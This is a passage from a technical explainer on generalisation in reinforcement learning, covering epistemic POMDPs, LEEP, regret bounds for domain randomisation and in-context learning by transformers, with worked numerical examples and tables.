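The agent may also be unable to observe the full state. Jeen added noise to the observations of a simulated walker and passed them to one part of the agent at a time. When B received the noisy observations, the agent calculated the wrong z and so pursued the wrong task, much as it would with a large reward error. When F and the policy received them, the agent had the right z but misidentified its current state, so it predicted from the wrong state. A larger d fixes neither problem, because the missing information isn't in the current observation. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement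 Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) instead gives F and B a memory of earlier observations and actions.

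## Why can even perfect pre-training leave an agent far from the best in a new environment?

So far, weak guarantees have come from gaps in training, such as too few source tasks or target conditions that training didn't cover. But even an agent that knows the distribution of tasks exactly, and whose target is drawn from that distribution, can do much worse than a policy made for the target.

### Opposite best actions

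A robot works in one of two equally likely buildings that look the same. On each of 100 steps it presses button A or button B. In the first building A earns 1 and B earns nothing, and in the second building the rewards are reversed. A policy that presses A with probability p earns 100p on average in the first building and 100(1 − p) in the second, so its mean value is

½ × 100p + ½ × 100(1 − p) = 50,

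whatever p is. Changing p from step to step makes no difference, because every step still earns ½ on average. A policy made for the building earns 100, so the mean regret is 50.

Every memoryless policy in this example is optimal on average. A training method can therefore have a shortfall of 0, the best result any sampling guarantee could promise, and still lose half the possible reward. More pre-training can't help, because the agent already knows both buildings and how likely each one is. It just doesn't know which one it is in today. (An agent with memory could recover most of the loss, since its first reward reveals the building.)

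Ye and colleagues, whose OMERM algorithm finds a policy close to optimal on average, generalise the example in their Proposition 3.2. They take M environments with a single state and a single step. In environment i, action i earns 1 and every other action earns 0. Let p_i be the probability of environment i and q_i the probability that the deployed policy takes action i. Its mean value is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + p_M q_M ≤ max p_i,

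because the q_i add up to 1. The best possible value is 1 in every environment, so the mean regret of any policy is at least 1 − max p_i. With ten equally likely environments, the regret is at least 0.9. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the lower bound is only 0.01, so the obstacle is serious only when no single environment dominates.

The proposition covers memoryless policies that don't know which environment they are in, though they may choose at random and use the step number. In the proof's example, an episode lasts one step, so there is nothing to remember and the bound also applies to agents with memory. When the same choice repeats over 100 steps, as in the button example, the restriction to memoryless policies matters a great deal.

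The proposition shows only that such families exist, but Ye and colleagues still draw a practical conclusion from it. They advise designers who can't tolerate a large regret to find a training environment close to the target and improve the policy there, instead of training on a diverse set of environments and hoping that the result generalises.

### A different standard from supervised learning

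Supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, rarely runs into this obstacle. Researchers compare a trained classifier with the one that has the lowest average error over the whole distribution, rather than with a separate classifier made for each example. If half of all photographs that look a certain way show a dog and half show a wolf, the best classifier is wrong on half of them, and researchers don't consider that a failure of training.

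In reinforcement learning, it is natural to compare an agent with the best possible one for its particular environment. The owner of a robot deployed in one building, for example, cares how well a robot could do in that building. Ye and colleagues point out that supervised learning never requires a solution that is optimal in each task. When they require only a policy that is optimal on average, the number of environments they need grows in much the same way as the number of examples in supervised learning.

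Even under the relaxed standard, the usual training objective can lead to a policy that is far from optimal on average when training is limited.

### What limited training hides

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the window of every enclosure, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. It can instead follow a picture of a hand-drawn map that always shows the right enclosure, but it has to learn to read the map.

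In the training zoos, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly. It then finds the otters 100% of the time by using the map, so training favours this strategy over looking through the windows. If the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it will find the otters in 80% of new zoos, although it would have found them in 95% by looking through the windows.

A robot that can't read the map is in much the same position as one that can't see it, even though formally nothing is hidden from it, because the picture determines where the otters are. Ghosh and colleagues call this implicit partial observability. They describe it with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of a task in which the agent doesn't see the full state. They call their version the epistemic POMDP because the partial observability comes from gaps in the agent's knowledge.

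1. Start with a prior, a probability distribution over the environments that might be the true one.
2. Update it on everything the agent observed in training. The result, the posterior, gives most weight to the environments that fit the observations.
3. At the start of each episode, draw one environment from the posterior without telling the agent which.
4. Let the agent act in that environment until the episode ends.

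Each candidate environment here is an entire contextual MDP. In the zookeeper example, a candidate specifies what every possible map means, including maps the robot has never seen.

A policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this problem. Given the training data D, the true environment is M with probability P(M | D), so the expected test return of a policy π is

Σ_M P(M | D) × J(M, π).

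The epistemic POMDP draws M with the same probabilities, so a policy's average return in it is the same sum. The policy with the highest average return in the POMDP therefore has the highest expected return at test time.

The equality depends on the prior being right. If the robot gives its map reading a 97% chance of being correct when the true figure is 80%, its POMDP policy will rely too much on the map, and the robot will do worse than it could.

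The two-buildings example is also a problem of this kind, with a posterior of one half for each building. More training would help the zookeeper, though, because it would learn to read more maps, but it would not help the robot with the buttons, because the two buildings look the same to the robot until it acts.

### Guessing until right

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task close to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing on the same picture until it is right, which ends the episode.

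Suppose that after training, the agent gives three labels probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a new picture. If it can guess only once, it should choose the first label. If it can keep guessing, the best strategy is to try the labels from most to least probable, without repeating any. It makes 0 wrong guesses with probability 0.5, 1 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.2, so it expects 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 wrong guesses.

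A memoryless policy can't eliminate labels, because the picture never changes. If it picks the correct label y with probability π_y each time, it needs 1/π_y guesses on average, of which 1/π_y − 1 are wrong. Its expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

0.5/π₁ + 0.3/π₂ + 0.2/π₃ − 1.

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one label to another makes no difference, so p_y/π_y² must be the same for every label. The best π_y is therefore proportional to the square root of p_y, which here gives 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26, and about 1.9 wrong guesses.

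| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Elimination, most likely label first | 0.7 |
| Most likely label first, then random guesses | 1.5 |
| Best memoryless random policy | 1.9 |
| All three labels equally often | 2 |
| The most likely label every time | No limit |

The last strategy guesses correctly on the first try half the time and otherwise repeats the same mistake forever. Standard training produces this strategy because the agent has learned the correct label for each training picture, and no policy can beat giving that label every time. Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on 10,000 pictures, and it learned this strategy. They compared it with an agent that guessed at random after a first mistake and with one that used elimination. All three did equally well on the training pictures, but the standard agent did worst on new ones. The experiment stopped each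 episode after 20 guesses, which limited the penalty for repeating a mistake.

### When the best training policy is the wrong one

A policy can be optimal in nearly every candidate environment and still be a bad choice. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' proofs, the agent either stays, which earns 0, or switches, which earns 1 per step in environment A and loses c per step in environment B. Suppose A has probability 0.99 and c is 199. Always switching is then optimal with probability 0.99, but it earns 0.99 − 1.99 = −1 per step on average. Choosing at random earns −0.5, and always staying earns 0.

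The policy can be "arbitrarily" poor only because increasing c increases the possible loss without limit. If every value lies between 0 and 1, a policy that is optimal with probability 0.99 has a mean regret of at most 0.01. The result therefore matters mainly for tasks with rare disasters, such as a robot falling down the stairs.

A second proof shows that the best memoryless policy at test may take an action that is optimal in no candidate environment.

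| | Stay | Switch 1 | Switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Environment B | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Switch 1 is best in environment A and switch 2 is best in environment B, but if the two environments are equally likely and the agent can't remember its rewards, it should stay. A designer who trains a policy for each environment and then chooses between them, or mixes them, will never find the policy of staying. The zookeeper example is similar, because in every zoo reading the map correctly works better than looking through the windows.

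Many training methods encourage randomness by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. Ghosh and colleagues prove that this can fail badly, even though the best memoryless policy often acts at random. In their example, the agent passes a series of forks, and the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right. If the agent reaches any other end, it returns to the start. The best memoryless policy chooses at random at the first fork and then keeps going in the same direction, so each trip succeeds with probability ½.

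Suppose the training method makes the agent take the wrong turn 10% of the time at every later fork. With ten forks, a trip succeeds with probability ½ × 0.9⁹ = 0.19. With fifty forks, the probability is 0.003, so the agent needs about 350 trips on average instead of 2. Removing all randomness wouldn't solve the problem either, because the agent would then always go to the same end, and half the time it would never reach the goal.

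The right amount of randomness therefore differs from state to state, depending on what the agent doesn't know. Rahme (2022) likewise argues in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* that adding uniform randomness everywhere is suboptimal and that it should instead reflect the agent's uncertainty. An entropy bonus gives exactly the right policy in some guessing tasks, but only if the agent's uncertainty happens to match the bonus.

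### LEEP

Solving the epistemic POMDP exactly is impractical for tasks with images, because nobody can list all the environments that fit the training data. Ghosh and colleagues' algorithm LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP) roughly approximates the problem by drawing several overlapping samples from the training levels and training one policy on each, so that the policies differ where the training data are ambiguous.

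LEEP then combines the policies. For each action, it takes the highest probability that any policy gives that action, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If all the policies choose left, the combined policy goes left. If three choose left and one chooses up, it goes left or up with equal probability, because the number of policies that choose an action doesn't matter. Training also penalizes each policy for differing from the combined one.

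The theorem behind the penalty is too loose to explain LEEP's results. Under the theorem, the combined policy's return in the approximate problem is at least the average return of the separate policies, minus their average disagreement times √2 r_max/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward. For γ = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, that factor is about 14,000, while the return can be at most 100. Guaranteeing an optimal policy with four ensemble members would require a penalty weight of about 3,500, but the weight in the experiments was 1.

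Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games in which earlier agents had shown a large gap between training and test performance. They trained an ensemble of four policies on 200 levels per game and compared it with PPO, a standard algorithm, plus an entropy bonus. LEEP scored clearly higher on new levels in three games, Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In the fourth, BigFish, it matched PPO and varied less between runs. LEEP also had a smaller training-test gap than PPO in all four games.

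With only 50 training levels of Maze, PPO got worse on new levels as it trained and ended below the random policy it had started from. LEEP avoided this. An ensemble without the penalty also did better than PPO in Maze but worse than LEEP, so both the ensemble and the penalty contributed.

### Later tests

Four games chosen for their large gaps are a favourable test for LEEP. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) ran it on all sixteen Procgen games, again with 200 training levels. LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in three games and lower in the other thirteen. The table gives scores on new levels for seven of the games, including scores for ExpGen, the paper's own method.

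| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 |

In the games where LEEP did worst, it failed to learn the training levels, so those results don't count against the theory of the epistemic POMDP. In Miner, it scored 1.9 on the training levels, compared with 11.3 for PPO. This may be because LEEP splits the same amount of experience among four policies. When training lasted twice as long, LEEP overtook PPO in Dodgeball, in line with the original result, but it still scored only 0.8 in Miner.

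ExpGen also uses disagreement within an ensemble to detect when the agent is unsure, but has the agent explore in response. It trains ten policies to collect reward and one separate policy to visit as many different states as possible. When enough of the ten agree on an action, the agent takes it. Otherwise it follows the exploring policy for a few steps, which may bring it to a state where enough of them agree.

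Exploring deliberately worked better than acting at random. In Maze, an ensemble that took random actions whenever it disagreed scored 6.2, while ExpGen, which explores deliberately, scored 8.2. The exploring behaviour also carried over well to new levels. With 200 training levels in Maze, its score was only 1.7% lower on new levels than on the training levels, compared with a drop of 38.8% for policies trained on the game's own reward.

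Memory alone was not enough. Zisselman and colleagues trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see only its own position. It solved 85% of the training mazes, apparently by working out which one it was in and recalling the route. In new mazes it did no better than chance.

A related idea is to imitate someone who has to explore. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, recorded people playing Maze and Heist with most of the screen hidden, and people guiding a robot to insert a peg without seeing the shape of the hole. Agents that imitated these recordings did better on new tasks than agents that imitated fully informed people. The paper's theorem bounds the mean regret, up to constants, by

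RH × [e + o + √(I |A| ln(|A|/δ)/m) + ln(|Π| m/δ)/n].

R is the largest return, and I measures how much the demonstrator knows about the particular task. |A| is the number of actions, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, m is the number of tasks, and n is the number of recordings per task. The error o is how often the agent fails to copy the recordings, and e is how often the demonstrator departs from the best policy for the task.

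Hiding information reduces I, but it may increase e, which more tasks can't reduce. A demonstrator who doesn't know which of the two buildings the robot is in can only guess the first button. In a maze with no penalty for delay, e can be 0, because exploring still leads to the goal. The bound is also very loose. With R = 1, H = 100, four actions, 200 tasks, 95% confidence and I = 1, the term with I alone is about 30 on a scale that goes up to 1.

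The epistemic POMDP also applies to agents that learn only from recorded data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the second never appears in the data. An agent that avoids unfamiliar actions always takes the first, but an agent trained on many models that fit the data briefly tries the second. It loses a little if the second action is worse and gains a lot if it is better. On 33 standard datasets, the paper's method performed about as well overall as the leading cautious methods and achieved the best results to date on 7. It did best on low-quality data.

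*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about language models that solve mathematics problems. An agent that must commit to one of four equally likely answers succeeds a quarter of the time, but an agent that can try an answer, see that it earns nothing and go back always succeeds eventually. A deployed model gets no reward, so it has to judge for itself whether an answer is wrong. Even so, the paper's training method outperformed standard ones on several mathematics benchmarks and used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO, a widely used method.

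### When the obstacle disappears

None of these lower bounds applies if a single memoryless policy is nearly optimal in every environment. If its value is within ε of the best in each one, its mean value is within ε of the mean of the best values. A policy that is optimal on average does at least as well, so its mean regret is also at most ε. CartPole with small changes in pole length may come close to this case. In Mráz and Biedenkapp's tests, agents that didn't know the length averaged only 19 points less out of 500 than agents that did. Whether a reasonable amount of training can find such a policy is a separate problem.

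The obstacle also disappears if the agent can see the context and knows what it means. If a red light marks the first building and a blue light the second, the policy "press A under red and B under blue" earns 100 in both. This is a special case of a shared policy, because the light is now part of the state. *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes several such methods, some that give the agent the context and some that infer it.

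But an agent that sees the context may still misread it. If the agent misreads the light in 20% of buildings, it earns 80 on average, and if it misreads the light in more than half of them, it would do better to ignore the light. In Procgen's Maze, the screen shows every wall and the goal, so a single memoryless policy could take the shortest route in every level. The agents trained on 200 levels had all the information they needed in each new maze, but most had not learned to use it.

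## How much of the shortfall can an agent recover by learning as it acts?

Zero-shot deployment allows an agent to remember the current episode. In the example of the two buildings with opposite buttons, this memory lets it recover almost the whole shortfall. The agent presses A on the first step, keeps pressing A if it earns 1, and otherwise presses B from then on. The first press is right half the time and the other 99 are always right, so the agent averages 99.5 out of 100, compared with 50 for a memoryless policy.

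The agent loses half a point because it has to find out which building it is in. It loses more if there are more possible buildings, if the rewards are noisy, or if a wrong first move does lasting damage.

### Domain randomisation as a latent MDP

Engineers who train robots in simulation often use domain randomisation. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new values for quantities the engineers don't know exactly, such as friction. The policy is often a network with memory, and it runs on the real robot without further training.

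*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) models this as a latent MDP, a set of M environments with the same states and actions. Each episode takes place entirely in one of them, chosen at random, and the agent does not know which. (The epistemic POMDP has the same structure, but its candidate environments reflect what remains uncertain after training.) The paper bounds the policy's zero-shot regret in the real environment, which it calls the sim-to-real gap, under four assumptions.

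- The real environment is one of the M simulated ones.
- The environments differ only in their transitions. The rewards and the starting state are the same in all of them, though the results extend easily to rewards that differ.
- Training succeeds completely. It finds the history-dependent policy with the highest mean value when all M environments are equally likely.
- From any state, the agent can reach any other state within D steps on average if it takes the best route. D is called the diameter.

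The agent earns at most 1 per step, so its regret can't exceed H. The bounds below hold up to constant factors, where S is the number of states.

| Case | Regret in the real environment | Growth with H |
|---|---|---|
| Any two environments differ by at least δ, in L1 distance, for some action in some state | At most DM³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ)/δ⁴ | log³H |
| Environments may be arbitrarily similar | At most D√(M³H log(MH)) | About √H |
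| No limit on the diameter | Can be of order H | H |

In the first two cases, the regret per step shrinks towards 0 as episodes get longer. This requires both randomisation and memory. Without randomisation, the agent may never have trained in anything like the real environment, and without memory it can't work out which environment it is in.

### The proof idea

Nobody knows what the optimal history-dependent policy does, so Chen, Hu and colleagues construct a simpler policy whose behaviour they can analyse. Suppose its regret is at most C in every environment. The trained policy has the highest mean value, so its mean regret is also at most C. No regret can be negative, so its regret in any one of the M environments is at most MC. For example, if M is 5 and C is 20, the trained policy's five regrets add up to at most 100, and in the worst case all of it occurs in the real environment.

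When the environments are distinguishable, the simpler policy works by elimination. The agent picks two candidate environments, goes to the state where an action's effects differ most between them, and tries that action many times. It then discards the candidate that fits the outcomes less well. After M − 1 comparisons, the remaining candidate is very probably the real environment, and the agent follows the best policy for it until the episode ends.

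The fastest route to the state the agent needs to test also depends on the unknown environment, so the agent tries each environment's fastest route in turn, for up to 2D steps each. The correct route takes at most D steps on average, so it reaches the state within 2D steps at least half the time. Each test then takes on the order of MD steps. Multiplying this by the M comparisons, and by another M to convert mean regret to regret in one environment, gives the DM³ in the bound.

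No reasonable number of tests can distinguish two almost identical environments, so the second construction doesn't require the agent to do so. The agent assumes that it is in the candidate with the highest achievable reward per step and follows the best policy for that candidate. If the observed transitions fit the candidate, the agent earns about that reward, which is at least as much as the real environment's best policy would earn. If the mismatch grows too large to be chance, the agent discards the candidate and moves on to the next. Following a wrong candidate for n steps can lose the agent about D√n in reward before the mismatch is clear. The total loss is largest when the agent follows each of the M candidates for H/M steps, which gives M × D√(H/M) = D√(MH), apart from a logarithmic factor.

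The shortfall must grow at least in proportion to √H in the worst case. Suppose one of several buttons gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε and the others do so with probability ½. Identifying the better button takes on the order of 1/ε² presses. If ε = 1/√H, the evidence is still weak when the episode ends after H steps, and an agent that keeps pressing a wrong button loses an average of ε × H = √H in total reward. With 10,000 steps, that is 100. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(DMH) for families of at least 100 environments and long enough episodes. The upper bound is larger by a factor of about M√D, so the growth with H is known up to logarithmic factors, but the growth with M and D is not.

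The upper bounds guarantee nothing unless episodes are extremely long. With five environments of diameter 10 and the unstated constants set to 1, the √H bound guarantees nothing at 10,000 steps. It allows a loss of 44% of the largest possible reward at a million steps, and 5% at 100 million. The log³H bound grows more slowly but starts much higher. With 1,000 states and δ = 0.5, it becomes smaller than the √H bound only at about 2 trillion steps. Chen, Hu and colleagues say that its dependence on M and δ may not be tight.

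### Long episodes and recoverable mistakes

These results don't contradict Ye and colleagues' proposition that in some families every policy has a large mean regret, however good its pre-training. That proposition concerns memoryless policies, and its proof uses single-step episodes, whereas the bounds for latent MDPs concern agents with memory in long episodes where mistakes can be undone.

The next table shows how much each of these differences matters. There are ten buttons, each equally likely to be the right one. The right button gives a reward of 1 per press, and the others give nothing. An agent with memory tries the buttons one by one and, if the episode is long enough, makes 4.5 wrong presses on average before finding the right one. In the last column, the first press locks the agent into that button for the rest of the episode.

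| Steps in the episode | Share of reward lost without memory | Lost with memory | Lost with memory if the first press is final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 4.5% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.45% | 90% |

The last column is essentially Chen, Hu and colleagues' example of why the diameter must be limited. In their version, the agent chooses among M actions at the start, and only one leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 forever. The others lead to states that give no reward and that the agent cannot leave.

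The theorem requires every state to be reachable from every other, and many ordinary tasks violate this assumption. The robot carrying a glass can't repair a broken one, and a dropped pole ends a CartPole episode. Memory may still help in such tasks, though the theorem doesn't cover them. An agent can probably tell from how the cart responds that a pole is long, well before the pole falls.

The number of environments matters too. If there are 1,000 buttons and only 100 steps, the agent usually doesn't find the right one and loses about 95% of the reward on average. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove that the regret can be of order H once there are at least H environments, even if a few numbers can describe each one.

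Real simulators usually draw friction from a continuous range, which contains infinitely many environments. The theorem for this case needs a smoothness assumption. The trained policy's value may change by at most L per unit of distance between environments close to the real one. If p is the probability that the simulator draws an environment within distance ε of the real one, the regret is at most of order

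(D√(dH), apart from logarithms)/p + Lε,

where d measures how complex the family is. For friction uniform between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 gives p = 0.2 for a real value well inside the range, so the first term is five times larger than it would be with p = 1. With three such parameters, a ball of radius 0.1 fills only 0.4% of the cube, and the factor is about 240. This is the same exponential growth that makes it expensive to cover a family with source tasks.

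L can also grow with the episode length H. If L is proportional to H and there is a single parameter, the best choice of ε gives a regret of order H^(3/4) instead of √H. If L has to come from the simulation lemma, it grows like H², and the bound is vacuous for long episodes for every ε. Chen, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires a distance for which L is not large.

### Transformers that learn from context

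All of these bounds assume that training finds the best policy with memory. This is far from certain, since Zisselman and colleagues' agent with memory failed in new mazes. Researchers who work on in-context reinforcement learning study when training can produce an agent that learns from its own experience. The agent is usually a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Its parameters are frozen, and it chooses each action by reading a record of its earlier actions and rewards in the new task. The record often spans several episodes, which is more than strict zero-shot deployment allows.

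*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the decision-pretrained transformer. Its training repeats three steps.

1. Draw a task from the pre-training distribution and record some behaviour in it, which may be random.
2. Look up the best action for that task.
3. Train the transformer to predict this action from the record.

The transformer's input doesn't identify the task that produced the record, so its most accurate prediction is the probability that each action is best given the record. In the two-building example, the prediction is 50% for each button when the record is empty and 100% for the correct button after one press. An agent that draws its actions from these probabilities is doing posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling. It picks a task at random, in proportion to the task's probability given the evidence, and acts as if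 it were in that task.

If the transformer fits the pre-training distribution exactly, known guarantees for posterior sampling apply to it. Over K episodes with rewards between 0 and 1 per step, its total regret is at most of order

C × H^(3/2) × S√(AK),

ignoring logarithms, where A is the number of actions. C is the largest ratio between a task's probability at test time and its probability in pre-training. If heavy carts make up 1% of the training tasks and 10% of the test tasks, C is at least 10.

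The ratio enters the bound because regret can't be negative. If no task is more than C times as common at test as in pre-training, the mean regret at test is at most C times the mean regret in pre-training. The extra factor of M in the analysis of domain randomisation arises the same way. The real environment had probability 1/M in the simulator and has probability 1 at deployment, so C = M.

With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a million episodes, the bound on the agent's loss, ignoring constants and logarithms, is 6% of the largest possible reward if C = 1 and 63% if C = 10. If a test task never occurs in pre-training, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. The transformer still did well on such tasks. In a dark 10 × 10 room with a hidden goal, it was trained on 80 goal positions and tested on 20 others. Given records of random behaviour that earned 1.1 on average,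 it earned 61.5.

Pre-training can also reveal structure that the tasks share. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, each described by five numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Standard Thompson sampling, which does not use this structure, has a regret bound of order √(1,000K), or about 32√K. The bound for the pre-trained transformer is of order 5√K, even if the records it trained on came from an algorithm that did not use the structure either.

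### How the guarantees depend on the pre-training data

No transformer fits its pre-training distribution exactly. Lin, Bai and Mei (2023), in *Transformers as Decision Makers*, bound the loss from training on n recorded runs of T steps each. Compared with the algorithm it should have learned, the transformer's total reward differs by at most of order

T²√R × [√(log(NT/δ)/n) + √e],

where N is the covering number of the class of transformers, δ is the permitted probability of failure, and e measures how closely the best transformer in the class can imitate the target algorithm. R compares the behaviour in the recordings with the behaviour that the transformer should produce. If the two are the same, R is 1.

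R can be enormous. In the two-building example, Thompson sampling guesses once and then presses the correct button 99 times. If the recordings come from random presses, each of those 99 choices doubles R, so R = 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Random presses almost never produce the long runs of correct choices that appear in the agent's own record once it performs well. The bound doesn't account for a network that generalises sensibly to such runs. But under the 2023 assumption of an exact fit, it doesn't matter how the recorded actions were chosen, provided they depended only on what the recording agent had observed and all the relevant records can occur.

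Lin and colleagues also prove that transformers of moderate size can imitate several near-optimal exploration algorithms. This shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will reach them. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) partly addresses this gap for the simpler problem of estimating a given policy's value. It proves that one of the parameter settings that minimize pre-training loss carries out temporal difference learning, a standard method for this problem.

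In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai (2026) prove that a network with only one simplified attention layer can learn to copy the updates of SARSA. SARSA is a classical algorithm that revises its estimate of an action's value using the reward and the next action's estimated value. Training converges to an exact copy if the network starts close enough to that copy and the pre-training tasks are varied enough. Roughly, the features, rewards and starting estimates must vary in every direction, because otherwise some errors in the copied rule would not affect the loss.

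An exact copy of SARSA works on any task that fits its input format, including tasks unlike those in pre-training, so the ratio C doesn't matter. But it makes no use of what is common in the pre-training distribution. In the two-building example, it would have to learn the value of each button from experience, while posterior sampling needs only one press. Relying on the distribution speeds up learning when the distribution is right, but weakens the guarantee when it is wrong.

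*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar hypothesis about why early agents of this type failed on unfamiliar tasks. The agents may have identified the pre-training task most similar to the new one and acted as if they were in it.

The balance of tasks matters as well as their variety. *Connect the Dots* (2026) analyses a minimal problem with two contexts and two actions. Training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, produces a policy that uses the context if both are common enough. If one action is best too often, the policy learns to prefer it regardless of context and generalises poorly when the distribution changes.

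Theorists have studied shifts in the task distribution more closely for prediction than for action. Ma and Wang (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, prove that a pre-trained transformer keeps the best possible rate of learning for every test distribution within a limited chi-squared divergence of the pre-training one. The chi-squared divergence, like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite if the test includes tasks that never occur in pre-training. *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by using a Wasserstein distance, and proves that the loss grows at most linearly with that distance. Neither result covers an agent whose actions determine what data it sees next. *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* (2026) states that existing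 work on in-context agents doesn't address which distribution of environments would be best for pre-training.

There is also evidence that trained transformers don't do posterior sampling. Chen, Du and colleagues tested two properties that any posterior sampler must have in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026). First, its choice must depend only on the relevant totals, such as how often each button was pressed and how much reward it gave, not on the order of the presses. Second, if the agent uses its own predictions to simulate the next steps of the task, its action probabilities after those steps must on average equal its current ones.

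Decision-pretrained transformers and two variants failed every test of the first property on simple tasks in which the agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown mean rewards. The second test requires predicting rewards, which only the variants can do, and they failed it in all but two settings. Redesigning the network to ignore the order in which the agent took its actions didn't solve the problem.

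The results undermine the argument that an agent has a regret guarantee because it is a posterior sampler. They don't show that these agents perform badly. Each test used 5,000 environments or imagined continuations, enough to detect quite small deviations, and some of the models still earned about as much reward as Thompson sampling.

### Several episodes in the test environment

Suppose the agent may use K episodes in the same unknown test environment and carry over what it learns from one to the next. This is no longer zero-shot deployment, but mistakes are easier to recover from because the environment resets before each new episode. For example, a robot that breaks a glass gets a new one in the next episode. Because of these resets, no limit on the diameter is needed.

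Ye and colleagues study the total regret over these K episodes, with at most 1 point of reward per episode. Their first result concerns one-step tasks in which each action has an unknown mean reward between 0 and 1, and any combination of means is possible. They compare an agent that knows the exact distribution of tasks with a standard exploration algorithm that knows nothing about it. As K grows, the informed agent's regret is eventually at least about one sixteenth of the standard algorithm's. If the standard algorithm loses 1,600 points, perfect pre-training can prevent at most about 1,500 points of that loss in the limit. Ye and colleagues suspect that the true factor is close to 1, which would mean that pre-training hardly reduces regret at all.

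This is because the distribution provides a fixed amount of information, while the amount the agent needs keeps growing. In the first episode, knowing the distribution may let the agent make a good choice instead of a random guess. After a million episodes, most of the remaining difficulty is telling apart actions with almost equal rewards in this environment, which the agent can learn only from the environment.

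The theorem holds for every distribution with a positive, continuous density over this family, however concentrated, but it doesn't extend to all families. In the two-building example, an agent that knows there are only two possibilities loses at most one point however long it stays, while a standard exploration algorithm keeps checking the other button from time to time.

For a fixed K, pre-training can help a great deal. Ye and colleagues' algorithm, Policy Collection-Elimination, prepares a short list of policies before deployment.

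1. Draw a sample of environments and train a nearly optimal policy for each.
2. Run every policy in every sampled environment and record its value.
3. Count a policy as covering an environment if it is nearly optimal there and scores about the same as in the environment it was made for.
4. Keep a small set of policies that covers almost all of the sample. If this set is too large for the sample to be reliable, double the sample and repeat.

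In the test environment, the agent starts with the policy that has the highest recorded value. If the policy's average reward is too far below that value to be bad luck, the agent discards it and tries the next one. The logic is the same as in the second construction for latent MDPs. Either the policy earns close to its recorded value, and regret is small, or the agent soon finds out that it doesn't.

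If K = 10,000 and a policy with a recorded value of 0.9 earns only 0.6 in the test environment, the algorithm's rule has the agent discard the policy after about 450 episodes, losing about 135 points.

The total regret is at most of order √(C(D)K), apart from a logarithmic factor and a smaller term. Here D is the distribution of environments, not the diameter, and C(D) is the smallest number of environments that together have probability at least 1 − 1/√K. The agent can ignore the rest because they occur with probability at most 1/√K and lose it at most K points, which adds at most √K to the expected regret.

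For K = 10,000, the environments on the list must have a combined probability of 99%. If the most common environment has probability ½, the next ¼, and so on, the first seven are enough, so C(D) = 7. Without constants and logarithms, the regret is about 265 points out of 10,000. If 1,000 environments are equally likely, C(D) is 990 and the regret is about 3,150 points.

Without pre-training, the usual bound is of order √(SAHK). For 1,000 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and 10,000 episodes, this is about 63,000 points, which is more than the agent could possibly lose, so the bound is vacuous. The bound with pre-training doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, but pre-training takes a lot of computation. It samples on the order of C(D)K environments, which is about 70,000 when C(D) = 7, and step 2 then requires almost 5 billion combinations of policy and environment.

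A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general. For any way of pre-training and then learning in the test environment, some distribution makes the regret at least of order √(C(D)K) or K, whichever is smaller. In the hard case, the environments are equally likely and each rewards a different action, so the agent has to test the actions one by one.

Real families may be easier than this, because C(D) counts environments while the agent only needs to choose among policies. If 1,000 equally likely buildings require only three policies, the agent has just three to try, but C(D) is still 990. Ye and colleagues suggest that further assumptions could replace the number of environments in the bound with the number of policies, but they leave this for future work.

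## If one policy suits every environment, can training find it?

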